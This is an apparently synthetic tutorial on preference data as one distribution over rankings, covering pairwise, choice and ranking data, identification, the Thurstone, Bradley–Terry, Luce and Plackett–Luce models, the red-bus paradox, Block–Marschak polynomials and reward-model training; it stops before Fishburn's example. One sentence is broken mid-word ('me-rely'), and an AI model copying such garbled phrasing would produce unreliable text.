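# Rankings, choices from a set and pairwise comparisons as data about one distribution of preferences

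## The three kinds of comparison data and the distribution behind them

Preference data record which of several things people prefer. Economists use them to forecast what shoppers will buy, psychologists to study judgment, and AI developers to train language models to give responses people like. Most of the data come in three forms. A respondent may rank all the items shown from best to worst (full-ranking data), pick one item from the set shown (choice data), or say which of two items is better (pairwise data). Pairwise data are choice data with sets of size two, but they are common enough to have their own models and literature.

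Rankings, choices from a set and pairwise comparisons can all be modelled as coming from one probability distribution over complete rankings. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook by Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo, uses this framing. Its first chapter covers random preferences and the types of comparison data, before later chapters cover methods of learning. The book grew out of lecture notes for a graduate course. The page for the autumn 2026 class, Stanford's *CS329H Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2026), describes the subject as central to modern language modelling, with foundations scattered across fields such as psychometrics, discrete choice and reinforcement learning.

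The form of the data strongly affects how much of the distribution we can recover, and collecting more answers of the same form does not always help.

### One question asked three ways

Suppose a canteen manager wants to know how staff like their curry: hot (a), medium (b) or mild (c). The manager could ask everyone to rank the three, which gives full-ranking data. Serving all three and counting the plates taken of each gives choice data. Serving only two each day, changing the pair from day to day, and counting the plates gives pairwise data.

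Developers of language models put the same kinds of question to annotators, people who judge a model's responses to a prompt. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, annotators first gave each response a quality score from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the responses to that prompt. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked for less: their annotators saw four responses and picked the best. Showing four was an economy, since a person who has read the prompt once can judge several responses to it. In early experiments the team had also asked for absolute scores, and found that people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions that way. Many accounts of the method use only two responses per question. In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*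 (2024), for example, annotators see a prompt with two completions and say which is preferable. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that these judgments serve.)

The Python library choix, which fits comparison models, also uses a different format for each kind of data. According to *Types of Data* in its manual, a pairwise comparison is entered as the winner followed by the loser, a choice as the winner and an unordered set of losers, and a ranking as an ordered list. The losers in a choice are unordered because the respondent didn't rank them.

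A ranking of n items contains n(n−1)/2 pairwise verdicts, as *BayesMallows* (2019), a paper on software for ranking data, points out, so a ranking of five responses contains ten. A pick from four contains three, the winner over each of the others. But the count leaves out important information in a ranking. All ten verdicts come from one person on one occasion, so an analyst can see which verdicts go together, which ten verdicts from ten different people would not show.

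### The preference distribution

A ranking here orders all the items from best to worst, without ties, so a≻b≻c means that a is best and c is worst. With n items there are n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 possible rankings, which is six for three items, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. A preference distribution ν assigns each ranking a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call ν the law of a random permutation. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) uses this term and also leaves out ties for simplicity.

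This framework assumes fairly little about people. Farias, Jagabathula and Shah (2009), in *A Non-parametric Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data*, use it to predict sales, assuming only that a customer has consistent (transitive) preferences when buying and chooses the product they like most of those on offer. The customer need not be aware of a complete ranking, so someone buying a curry only has to know how they feel about the curries in front of them. The three argue that, under these assumptions, the framework covers essentially every existing model of choice.

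The probabilities in ν can mean two things. If ν describes a population, ν(a≻b≻c) is the share of people who hold that ranking. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) takes this view and treats each ranking as a type of consumer. But ν can also describe one person whose ranking changes and is drawn anew from ν on each occasion. Regenwetter (2011) opens with an example in which a doctoral student named Jim meets his advisor three times a week and each time lets the advisor choose between two places on campus. After offering the alumni center or the business library 30 times, Jim can calculate how often the advisor picks each.

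Preferences can vary both between people and within one person. If each person has their own distribution over rankings, the average of those distributions is also a distribution over rankings, and it predicts total sales just as well. Farias and colleagues therefore call the extra layer of individual distributions superfluous for their purposes.

For other purposes, it matters whether preferences differ between people or vary within each person. For example, half the staff at one canteen might always want hot curry and the other half mild, while at another each person might choose at random every day, with equal probability. On average, sales would be the same in both. But if the canteen stopped cooking hot curry, the same half of the staff would lose out every day in the first case, while in the second everyone would lose out on some days. An analyst with only one anonymous answer per person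 cannot tell the two cases apart. Lasting differences between people are called heterogeneity, and distinguishing them from noise in each person's answers generally requires several answers from the same person.

We cannot tell from agreement rates alone how much of the disagreement in annotation data comes from unsteady judgment and how much from settled differences in taste. On four-way comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. They report that even people who understand the task similarly and try to be consistent disagree a good deal.

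### From the distribution to the answers

Given ν, the probability of any answer follows by addition.

A **full ranking** is one draw from ν, so a respondent writes a≻b≻c with probability ν(a≻b≻c). If the question shows only some of the items, the answer is the order of those items in the draw. Questions about a language model's responses have to be limited in this way when the model could produce endlessly many.

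**Choice from a set S.** The respondent picks x whenever the draw puts x above everything else in S. So

P(x chosen from S) = the sum of ν(r) over all rankings r that put x above the rest of S.

*Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* and Farias and colleagues both write the rule this way, in different symbols. The positions of items outside S in the ranking don't matter.

In a **pairwise comparison**, the probability that x beats y is the total weight of the rankings that put x above y. This is the same sum as for a choice from a set S, with S = {x, y}. The probabilities that x beats y and that y beats x add up to one.

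With these rules, anyone who knows ν can compute every choice probability and every pair probability, but recovering ν from these probabilities is much harder and sometimes impossible.

The rules also allow for some behaviour that looks irrational. Pairwise answers can form a cycle, with a over b, b over c and c over a, and the software in *BayesMallows* can handle such patterns. No single ranking could produce this cycle, but a changeable person who draws a new ranking for each question could, even though each ranking is consistent.

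### Two populations that pairwise questions cannot separate

The canteen could serve either of two populations of staff. In population A, half the staff rank the curries hot, medium, mild, and the other half rank them mild, medium, hot. In population B, equal shares of the staff hold each of the six possible rankings.

| Ranking | Share in A | Share in B |
|---|---|---|
| a≻b≻c | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| a≻c≻b | 0 | 1/6 |
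| b≻a≻c | 0 | 1/6 |
| b≻c≻a | 0 | 1/6 |
| c≻a≻b | 0 | 1/6 |
| c≻b≻a | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The rankings that place hot (a) above medium (b) are a≻b≻c, a≻c≻b and c≻a≻b. Their weights are 1/2, 0 and 0 in A and 1/6 each in B, so they sum to 1/2 in both.

The rankings that place hot above mild are a≻b≻c, a≻c≻b and b≻a≻c, and their shares again sum to 1/2 in both A and B. The rankings that place medium above mild are a≻b≻c, b≻a≻c and b≻c≻a, and their shares also sum to 1/2 in both. Every pair therefore splits 50–50 in both populations.

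When all three curries are on the counter, medium sells to people who rank b first (b≻a≻c or b≻c≻a). Nobody in population A has either ranking, so medium never sells, and hot and mild each account for half the sales. In population B, medium sells to 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 of the staff, and hot and mild also sell to 1/3 each.

A canteen that had only ever cooked two curries at a time would have identical sales records for A and B, but its sales on the first day it offered all three would differ greatly between the two populations. The records count each pair separately, so they don't show how each person's preferences combine across pairs, which is where the populations differ. In A, everyone who prefers hot to medium also prefers medium to mild, while in B only a third of those who prefer hot to medium do.

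Always putting out every dish would also be a mistake, because choices from the full set can hide differences that pairs reveal. Consider population C, where half the staff hold a≻c≻b and half hold c≻a≻b. This pattern is odd for curry but natural if b is a dish that nobody likes. With all three dishes on the counter, C looks the same as A, since half the plates go to a, half to c and none to b. In pairs, b ties with each rival in A, where it is everyone's second choice, and loses every time in C, where it is everyone's last. So neither the choices from the full set nor the pair probabilities determine the other.

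The same problem exists for AI responses. Let a be a long, detailed answer, c a terse one and b something in between. If annotators pick only the best of the three, b can end up with zero wins, just like a response with a glaring error, even if b is a sensible compromise.

### Identification, and why more data may not help

A form of data identifies a quantity if unlimited data of that form would determine its value. Stanford's *Glossary* applies the same idea to models, which are identified when the observable data determine their parameters uniquely. Pairwise data on every pair identify the pair probabilities but, as A and B show, not the share of people who would pick b from all three, so they cannot identify ν either. Full rankings identify ν, because the observed share of each ranking approaches its probability as the number of rankings grows.

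Having too little data is a different problem, which more answers can fix. If hot and medium truly split 50–50, a sample of 100 people gives an estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 reduces that to half a point. But no number of pairwise answers would distinguish A from B. Even a billion would show three ties and leave the canteen as unsure about medium as before. Asking a few people to choose from all three curries would help far more. If ten people do so and the population is B, the chance that none of them takes medium is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%.

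Pairwise data generally supply too few equations to determine ν. Each observed share is a sum of some of the unknown probabilities in ν. With three items there are six unknowns, and pairwise data supply three equations, plus one more because the probabilities add up to one. With ten items there are 45 pairs and more than 3.6 million unknowns. *Sparse Choice Models* (2010) states that such partial data "most certainly does not completely identify" the distribution over rankings. *Computing Choice* (2021), a book chapter, studies when the whole distribution can still be identified from pairwise comparisons or from the shares of people who put each item in each position. Choice shares from every possible subset of the items determine ν for three items, but not in general for four or more.

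Data that fall well short of identifying ν can still be good enough for forecasting. Farias and colleagues keep every distribution that fits the observed sales and report the lowest revenue that any of them implies. If all three pairs split 50–50, for instance, medium's share of a three-way choice could be anything from zero, as in population A, to one half, as in a population split evenly between b≻a≻c and c≻a≻b, so a cautious canteen would plan for zero. On a US carmaker's dealership sales of small SUVs, their method predicted sales rates about 20% more accurately than two standard models with more built-in structure.

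*Sparse Choice Models* selects instead the distribution that uses the fewest rankings. This seems to me-

rely move the problem when every pair ties. Three different populations of two rankings each would fit (A is one of them), and the rule has no ground for preferring any of the three. It also excludes population B, even if B is the truth.

### How comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is a model that gives each AI response a score, and developers fit it to human comparisons. The procedure of Ziegler and colleagues shows the steps. A language model writes four responses to a prompt, and an annotator picks the best. The reward model, itself a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number, scores all four. A formula turns the scores s₁ to s₄ into predicted probabilities:

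P(response i picked) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)).

Training adjusts the reward model to raise the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the annotators' picks. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style in which the model continued a text, and the team used 60,000 for summaries.

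With two responses instead of four, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between the two scores determines the odds that one response is preferred to the other. The model is still used; for example, *GRAM* (2025) fine-tunes its reward model with a Bradley–Terry loss plus a regularization term.

Reward models also have a harmless identification problem. Adding ten to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted probabilities, so comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Ziegler and colleagues rescale the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1.

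Giving each response only one score causes a more serious problem. The formula assumes that the odds between two responses stay the same whatever other responses are available, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to Stanford's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the textbook, this assumption reduces an exponentially large space of preferences to a linear number of parameters. For three responses, it reduces the five free probabilities in ν to two differences between scores.

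Suppose that a, b and c are now three responses to one prompt, and that a developer fits scores to unlimited answers from each of the three populations. The best-fitting scores depend on the question:

| Population | Scores from pairs | Scores from best-of-three picks |
|---|---|---|
| A | a, b and c equal | a and c equal, b far below |
| B | a, b and c equal | a, b and c equal |
| C | a and c equal, b far below | a and c equal, b far below |

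"Far below" means that lowering b's score always improves the fit, so the score keeps falling until the developer stops training or a penalty on extreme scores limits it. In population A, the annotators and their preferences are the same for both kinds of data. But a language model trained against the pairwise scores isn't discouraged from giving the compromise response, while one trained against the best-of-three scores learns to avoid it almost entirely.

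## From 1927 to 1960: one score per item links all three forms

The one-score formula used in reward models comes from psychology and statistics, where it developed between the 1920s and the 1950s. L. L. Thurstone, then Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, then Duncan Luce proposed ways to give every item a single number and compute people's answers from those numbers. Luce's version covers all three forms of data, so one set of scores determines the whole preference distribution ν.

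### Thurstone's noisy utilities

Thurstone, a psychologist, published a law of comparative judgment in 1927. The idea is that an item makes a stronger or weaker impression on a person from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. In modern terms, item i has a fixed score uᵢ and a utility that varies:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + Xᵢ,

where Xᵢ is random noise. Models of this kind are called random utility models. Sorting the items by their utilities gives a complete ranking, so every such model implies some distribution ν, as long as ties have probability zero.

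Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise. In the simplest version, Case V, the noise has the same variance for every item and the same correlation for every pair. If the noise is independent with variance 1, then

P(i beats j) = Φ((uᵢ − uⱼ)/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The √2 is there because the difference between two independent noise terms has variance 2.

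Setting the correlation to zero loses no generality. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that equally correlated normal noise behaves like independent noise plus one shared term. The shared term shifts all the items by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot be detected from choice data.

Thurstone treated the normal distribution as provisional and suggested trying others, such as a triangular one.

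### Bradley, Terry and Luce

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength vᵢ, whose logarithm is the score uᵢ:

P(i beats j) = vᵢ/(vᵢ + vⱼ) = 1/(1 + exp(−(uᵢ − uⱼ))).

In the Bradley–Terry model, an item twice as strong as its rival has a two-in-three chance of winning. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, calling its parameters "playing strengths", and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

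Both models predict the result for one pair from the results for two others. Suppose a beats b two times in three, and b beats c equally often. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so a beats c with odds of 4:1, or 80.0% of the time. Under Thurstone's Case V the figure is 80.6%. An analyst would need about 21,000 answers on a against c alone to reduce the standard error for that pair to half the gap between the two predictions. Luce published a table of such near-identical predictions in 1959.

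Luce started from the choice probabilities themselves, with no inner scale. Luce's choice axiom concerns what happens when a set shrinks. If S′ is part of S, the probability of choosing i from S′ should equal the probability of choosing i from S, given that the choice from S falls in S′. For example, if four diners in seven take hot curry, two take medium and one takes mild, then without mild on the counter hot should get 4/(4+2) of the orders. When no probability is zero, the axiom amounts to independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Luce proved that it holds exactly when every item has a strength such that

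P(i chosen from S) = vᵢ / (sum of vⱼ over all j in S).

For a set of two, this formula is the Bradley–Terry model. With vᵢ = exp(sᵢ), it is the formula Ziegler and colleagues used for picks from four responses. In an account published by Access Magazine, Daniel McFadden describes drawing on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to develop the multinomial logit, in which an option's score depends on attributes such as its cost.

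Pairwise data alone cannot test Luce's axiom directly, because removing an item from a pair leaves no choice to make. They can test one of its consequences, the product rule, which requires the win probabilities around any cycle of items to have the same product in both directions. In the example above, the product for a over b, b over c and c over a is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, which equals the product for the reverse, 1/3 × 1/3 × 4/5. Population A from the canteen passes this test because all its pairs tie, but it violates IIA badly when all three curries are available. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* extends the product rule to data on other collections of sets.

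### From repeated choice to a ranking

To get a ranking from Luce's formula, let the respondent choose the best item, set it aside, choose the best of the rest, and so on. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives the Plackett–Luce model:

P(1≻2≻…≻n) = v₁/(v₁+v₂+…+vₙ) × v₂/(v₂+…+vₙ) × … × vₙ₋₁/(vₙ₋₁+vₙ).

*Choosing to Rank* (2018) points out that repeated selection produces a Plackett–Luce distribution whenever the choices satisfy IIA. Koyejo's *Human Preference Models* lists rank-ordered logit and exploded logit as other names for the model.

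Suppose hot (a), medium (b) and mild (c) have strengths 4, 2 and 1.

| Ranking | First choice × second choice | Probability | In 105ths |
|---|---|---|---|
| a≻b≻c | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 | 40 |
| a≻c≻b | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 | 20 |
| b≻a≻c | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 | 24 |
| b≻c≻a | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 | 6 |
| c≻a≻b | 1/7 × 4/6 | 2/21 | 10 |
| c≻b≻a | 1/7 × 2/6 | 1/21 | 5 |

The rankings with a first have total probability 60/105 = 4/7, which is the probability of choosing a from all three. The rankings with a above b have total probability (40 + 20 + 10)/105 = 70/105 = 2/3, which is what Bradley–Terry gives for strengths 4 and 2. The other pairs also match Bradley–Terry: b beats c with probability 70/105 = 2/3, and a beats c with probability 84/105 = 4/5.

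The pair probabilities are correct because c's presence never changes the odds between a and b. Those odds are 4:2 whether the respondent picks one of the two first or picks c first and then chooses between them. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) calls this property context independence. An analyst with a ranking of three items doesn't need to know whether the respondent ranked only those three or a longer list that someone later cut down.

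If the model is correct, then, rankings, choices and pairwise answers are all evidence about the same strengths, and an analyst can pool them.

This doesn't carry over to questions about the worst item. In the table, c comes last with probability 64/105, b with 30/105 and a with 11/105. When only a and b are on offer, the odds that b rather than a comes last are 2:1. When c is also on offer, they are 30:11, or about 2.7:1. Answers to "which do you like least?" therefore violate IIA, even though answers to "which do you like best?" satisfy it. Luce proved in 1959 that this happens in any model with independent, identically distributed noise, unless all the items are equally popular.

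Yellott gets round the problem by reversing the scores but not the noise when the respondent looks for the worst item. The worst picks then follow Luce's formula, with strengths 1/4, 1/2 and 1. But c is worst with probability 60/105 instead of 64/105, so no single distribution over rankings produces both the best and worst picks.

### What pairwise data recover if the model is right

Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds that one item is preferred to another equal the difference between their scores. A canteen that has only compared hot curry with medium and medium with mild can add the two differences to get the log-odds for hot against mild. In general, pairwise data fix all the scores up to an added constant if the comparisons connect all the items, directly or through other items. Fang and colleagues state this condition and set the constant by requiring the scores to add up to zero. If the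 canteen compares its curries only with one another and its desserts only with one another, the scores of the two groups have no common scale.

Under the Plackett–Luce model, the scores determine the whole distribution ν. A general distribution over rankings of n items has n! − 1 free parameters, while the model has n − 1, so ten items require nine parameters instead of 3,628,799.

Even if comparisons connect all the items, a finite number of answers may not be enough for an estimate to exist. Ford showed in 1957 that the best-fitting scores are finite only if, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. An item that wins every comparison gets an infinite score. Likewise, b's score fell without limit in population C because b lost every time.

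The comparisons used to train a reward model normally don't connect in this way, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Scores for different prompts are related only because one neural network computes them all. Fang and colleagues explain that sharing a network also lets the reward model predict preferences between responses nobody has compared. Those predictions depend on how the network generalizes as well as on the comparisons.

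Reducing the distribution to n − 1 numbers loses information. When every pair ties, Bradley–Terry fits equal strengths, and Plackett–Luce then reconstructs population B even if the staff are population A.

Bradley–Terry also rules out some patterns in the pairwise comparisons themselves. If a beats b at least half the time and b beats c at least half the time, then a must beat c at a rate no lower than either of those. So no set of scores can reproduce a cycle like the one in rock–paper–scissors.

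### Which noise gives Luce's formula

Luce's model is also a random utility model, but its noise follows the Gumbel (double exponential) distribution instead of the normal. The Gumbel distribution has the cumulative distribution function exp(−exp(−x)). Holman and Marley proved that this noise produces Luce's formula exactly.

This can be explained as a race in which each item i arrives after an exponentially distributed waiting time with rate vᵢ, so stronger items tend to arrive sooner. The chance that item i arrives first is vᵢ divided by the sum of all the rates, which is Luce's formula. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so after each arrival the remaining waits have the same distributions as at the start, and the order of arrival follows Plackett–Luce. Minus the logarithm of each waiting time is a utility equal to the item's score plus Gumbel noise, and the shortest wait gives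 the largest utility.

For pairs, other noise distributions do the same job. Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that a model with independent, identically distributed noise matches Bradley–Terry exactly when the difference between two noise terms follows a logistic distribution. Gumbel noise has this property, and so does Gumbel noise with its sign reversed. The reversed version is easy to work out for strengths 4, 2 and 1:

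| Probability | Gumbel noise | Reversed Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| a beats b | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| b beats c | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| a beats c | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| a chosen from all three | 60/105 | 64/105 |
| b chosen from all three | 30/105 | 30/105 |
| c chosen from all three | 15/105 | 11/105 |

A canteen with unlimited pairwise sales records would fit the same scores in both cases, but its forecast for hot curry in a three-way choice would differ by nearly four percentage points. Pairwise data can therefore determine the scores without determining ν, because getting from scores to rankings requires a noise distribution that can't be identified from the pairs. In 1964 Laha constructed another noise distribution, neither Gumbel nor reversed Gumbel, that also gives logistic differences. Its formula fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

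Yellott shows that, for three or more items, a model that adds random noise to each item's score is equivalent to Luce's axiom if and only if the noise is Gumbel, up to a change of location and scale. The result assumes that the noise is independent across items and has the same distribution for each, so that items differ only in their scores. The difference between two noise terms must also have a continuous cumulative distribution function that increases strictly over the whole real line, which excludes noise confined to a finite range. Finally, the experiment must be complete, which for three items means that it gives the choice probabilities for every pair and for the triple.

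"Equivalent" means that the two theories allow exactly the same sets of choice probabilities as the scores vary. A single experiment may not distinguish theories that aren't equivalent. For example, if three items have equal scores, every noise distribution in the class predicts a three-way tie, so the data give no information about which distribution is correct.

Yellott proved a similar uniqueness result for other noise distributions whose characteristic function (Fourier transform) is never zero. He conjectured that this condition was unnecessary, but later found a counterexample. Pairs alone are enough to identify normal noise, because Cramér proved in 1936 that if the sum of two independent variables is normal, both variables are normal. In practice, the small gap between 80.0% and 80.6% makes the test hard.

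Choice data cannot identify the noise unless the noise is assumed to be independent, because any amount of noise shared by all the items would leave the choices unchanged. The glossary to Stanford's textbook describes IIA as equivalent to independent Gumbel noise in random utility models, but this equivalence holds only within Yellott's class. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) credits McFadden with showing in 1974 that Luce's formula implies this noise, but according to Yellott, McFadden's proof needed an extra technical assumption.

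Yellott also derived Gumbel noise from a weaker assumption than Luce's axiom. Suppose someone can have a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, and the host puts out k identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should stay the same. Within Yellott's class, only Gumbel noise guarantees this. The best of k Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw plus log k, so the best score for each drink rises by the same amount. If the noise were confined to a finite range, the person would almost always choose the highest-scoring drink once k was large enough.

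The derivation gives every cup of coffee an independent draw of noise, as though a person could be in the mood for one cup but not for the identical cup beside it. This is harmless when every drink is duplicated equally, but it matters a great deal when only one drink is duplicated.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The economist Gérard Debreu raised this problem in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using recordings of Debussy and Beethoven as his example. *Debreu’s choice model* presents the problem in its now famous form, with buses.

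Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour, which no commuter cares about. We would expect half the commuters to keep driving and a quarter to take each bus. But under Luce's axiom the odds between car and blue bus must stay at 1:1, and the odds between the two buses are also 1:1, so each option gets a third. The model therefore predicts that one commuter in six will stop driving when the red bus is added.

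Pairwise data would not reveal the problem. If half the commuters rank the car first and half rank it last, with the buses in random order, all three pairs tie, as they did in populations A and B.

The same thing can happen when annotators pick the best of four AI responses. Suppose half of them prefer detailed answers and half prefer terse ones, and the four responses are one terse answer and three paraphrases of the same detailed answer. The terse answer gets half the picks and each paraphrase gets a sixth. The best-fitting strengths make the terse answer three times as strong as each paraphrase, so the reward model predicts that it would beat a paraphrase 75% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) warn in *RLHF and IIA* that because training algorithms assume IIA, they can reward responses that go against people's preferences. They add that this makes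 it harder to develop new kinds of questions for annotators.

### Correlated noise, nests and mixtures

One reply to Debreu is to let the noise be correlated. If a commuter is in the mood for one bus, the same commuter is probably in the mood for the other. Koyejo's slides propose jointly normal noise with a general covariance matrix, and Thurstone's theory allowed for this before Case V simplified it away. With equal scores, unit variances and noise for the car that is independent of the buses, the car's predicted share rises with the correlation between the buses:

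| Correlation between the buses | Car's share of three-way choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.9 | 45% |
| 1 | 50% |

All three pairs remain tied throughout, so in this example an analyst needs three-way choices to estimate the correlation.

The nested logit gets a similar effect with a simpler formula. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* introduces it through the same paradox. The analyst groups similar options into nests, and each nest competes as if it were one item. In the bus example, if every option has strength 1, the nest of two buses has strength 2^λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The car's share is 1/(1 + 2^λ), which is a third when λ = 1, about 41% when λ = 0.5, and close to half when λ is near zero. IIA still holds within a nest. The drawback is that the analyst has to decide which options belong together, which is easy for buses but may be much harder for AI responses.

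A third approach, the mixed logit, lets people differ. Each type of person h makes up a share ωₕ of the population and has its own strengths, and the overall choice probability is an average:

P(i chosen from S) = sum over h of ωₕ × P(i chosen from S by type h).

Suppose half the commuters have strengths of 9 for the car and 1 for each bus, and the other half have strengths of 1 for the car and 9 for each bus. Each group's choice probabilities satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but the average across such groups generally doesn't.

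| Choice | Car lovers | Bus lovers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, when only the blue bus is available | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Car, from all three | 82% | 5% | 44% |
| Blue bus, from all three | 9% | 47% | 28% |

Every car lover chooses the car over the blue bus with odds of 9:1, and every bus lover with odds of 1:9, whether or not the red bus is running. For the town as a whole, the red bus moves the odds from 1:1 to about 1.5:1 in favour of the car, because it attracts 47% of the bus lovers and only 9% of the car lovers. Car lovers then make up about 63% of the commuters who still choose the car or the blue bus. IIA would hold for the town if the red bus drew the same share of both types, or if both types had the same odds between car and blue bus.

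With enough types, a mixture can come as close as we like to any preference distribution. For three items, we can give each of the six rankings its own type, with strengths such as 10,000, 100 and 1 assigned in the order of that ranking. Nearly everyone of that type will then report that ranking, and the shares of the types can match any ν. But with one type per ranking, the model needs at least as many free numbers as ν itself, because the shares alone are n! − 1 free numbers.

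A population can violate IIA even when every person in it satisfies the axiom. It can also satisfy IIA when none of its members choose at random. For example, the table for strengths 4, 2 and 1 could describe 105 people with permanently fixed rankings, 40 of whom always prefer hot to medium and medium to mild. Plackett–Luce would fit their answers perfectly even though their tastes differ, so a good fit is no evidence that people share the same tastes.

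## From 1960: what choices from every subset reveal about the rankings

Luce's model lets an analyst infer rankings from choices, but only if each item has a single score. Suppose the analyst drops that assumption but knows the choice probabilities for every subset of the items, a collection called a choice system. Could some preference distribution ν have produced it, and if so, is ν unique?

H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak supplied the main tool around 1960, and Jean-Claude Falmagne used it to answer the first question in 1978. The answer to the second is yes for three items but not in general for four or more.

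### Block–Marschak polynomials

Some canteen staff pick medium curry (b) when only medium and mild (c) are available. If hot (a) were added, some of them would still pick medium and the rest would switch to hot. Those who would switch must rank a≻b≻c, and their share of all staff is P(b from {b,c}) − P(b from {a,b,c}).

Block–Marschak polynomials extend this subtraction to larger sets. For an item x in a set A,

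q(x, A) = the sum of (−1)^k × P(x from B) over all sets B that contain A,

where k is the number of items in B but not in A. With four items, for example,

q(a, {a,b}) = P(a from {a,b}) − P(a from {a,b,c}) − P(a from {a,b,d}) + P(a from {a,b,c,d}).

If the choices come from a distribution ν, then q(x, A) is the total weight of the rankings that place x above the rest of A and below everything outside A. In the example, these rankings are c≻d≻a≻b and d≻c≻a≻b.

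The alternating signs prevent double counting. We start with everyone who prefers a to b, then subtract those who also prefer a to c and those who also prefer a to d. Anyone who prefers a to b, c and d has now been subtracted twice, so the last term adds them back once. Saito (2019) gives the general proof in *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models*.

### Falmagne's theorem

A share of the population can't be negative, so a choice system that comes from some ν has no negative Block–Marschak polynomials. Falmagne proved the converse, that if none of the polynomials is negative, at least one distribution over rankings produces exactly those choice probabilities. According to Saito, the economists Barberá and Pattanaik reached the same result in 1986 without knowing of Falmagne's.

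A system fails if, for example, half the staff choose hot over medium but 60% choose hot when mild is also on the counter. Then q(a, {a,b}) = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. This should be the share of staff who rank c≻a≻b, which cannot be negative, so no distribution fits. If people take their favourite of the dishes on offer, adding mild can lower the share who choose hot but cannot raise it.

The rule that an item's share never rises when the set grows is called regularity. *Random Preference Model* (Ghaderi, Jedidi and colleagues, 2025) notes that regularity is sufficient for some distribution of rankings to produce the choices when there are three items, but not when there are four. For example, suppose a gets 50% of the choices against b, 45% when either c or d is added, and 30% when both are. These shares satisfy regularity, but no distribution of rankings can produce them. Anyone who switches away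 from a when both c and d are added must prefer c to a or d to a. Each of these groups accounts for 5 points, so a can lose at most 10 points, but it loses 20. The polynomial is therefore negative, since 0.5 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.3 = −0.1.

A diagram helps show why non-negative polynomials are enough. Samuel Fiorini used it in 2004 in a short proof of Falmagne's theorem, and *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (Doignon and Saito, 2022) explains that proof. The diagram has a point for every subset of the items, including the full set and the empty set. For each item x in a set A, an arrow carrying the amount q(x, A) runs from A to the set that remains after removing x.

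Each ranking is a path from the full set to the empty set that removes the best item first, then the second best, and so on. The path for a≻b≻c≻d is

{a,b,c,d} → {b,c,d} → {c,d} → {d} → empty set.

In any choice system, the amount that flows into each intermediate set equals the amount that flows out. If no amount is negative, an analyst can construct a distribution over rankings by repeatedly following a path of arrows with positive amounts from the full set to the empty set. Each time, the analyst gives the corresponding ranking a weight equal to the smallest amount on the path, then subtracts that weight from every arrow on the path. Each round reduces the amount on at least one arrow to zero, so the procedure ends, and the weights add up to one.

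The analyst may have to decide which arrow to follow out of a set, and different decisions can lead to different distributions.

### Three items: every ranking recovered

With three items, these decisions make no difference. The arrow from {y,z} to {z} belongs to only one ranking, x≻y≻z, so the amount on it is the weight of that ranking:

ν(x≻y≻z) = P(y from {y,z}) − P(y from {x,y,z}).

The canteen can now tell populations A and B apart, even though every pair ties in both. In A, where medium never sells in a three-way choice, the formula gives a≻b≻c a share of 1/2 − 0 = 1/2 and a≻c≻b a share of 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. In B, it gives each of these rankings a share of 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. So the canteen can learn what share of its staff holds each of the six rankings without asking anyone to rank anything.

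It would need more answers than a survey of rankings, though. If 1,000 people choose from each set and the truth is B, the estimated share for a≻b≻c has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. With 1,000 full rankings, the standard error is 1.2 points.

### Fishburn's example with four items

In 1998, Peter Fishburn published the standard example of two distributions that no choice system can separate. In the canteen, let a now be a hot curry, b a mild curry, c a hot soup and d a mild soup, and suppose that everyone prefers curry to soup.

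- In population D, half the staff rank a≻b≻c≻d and half rank b≻a≻d≻c.
- In population E, half rank a≻b≻d≻c and half rank b≻a≻c≻d.

In D, people either like their food hot or like it mild. In E, the people who like hot curry want mild soup, and the people who like mild curry want hot soup. The two populations have no ranking in common, but they make the same choices from all 11 sets of two or more dishes:

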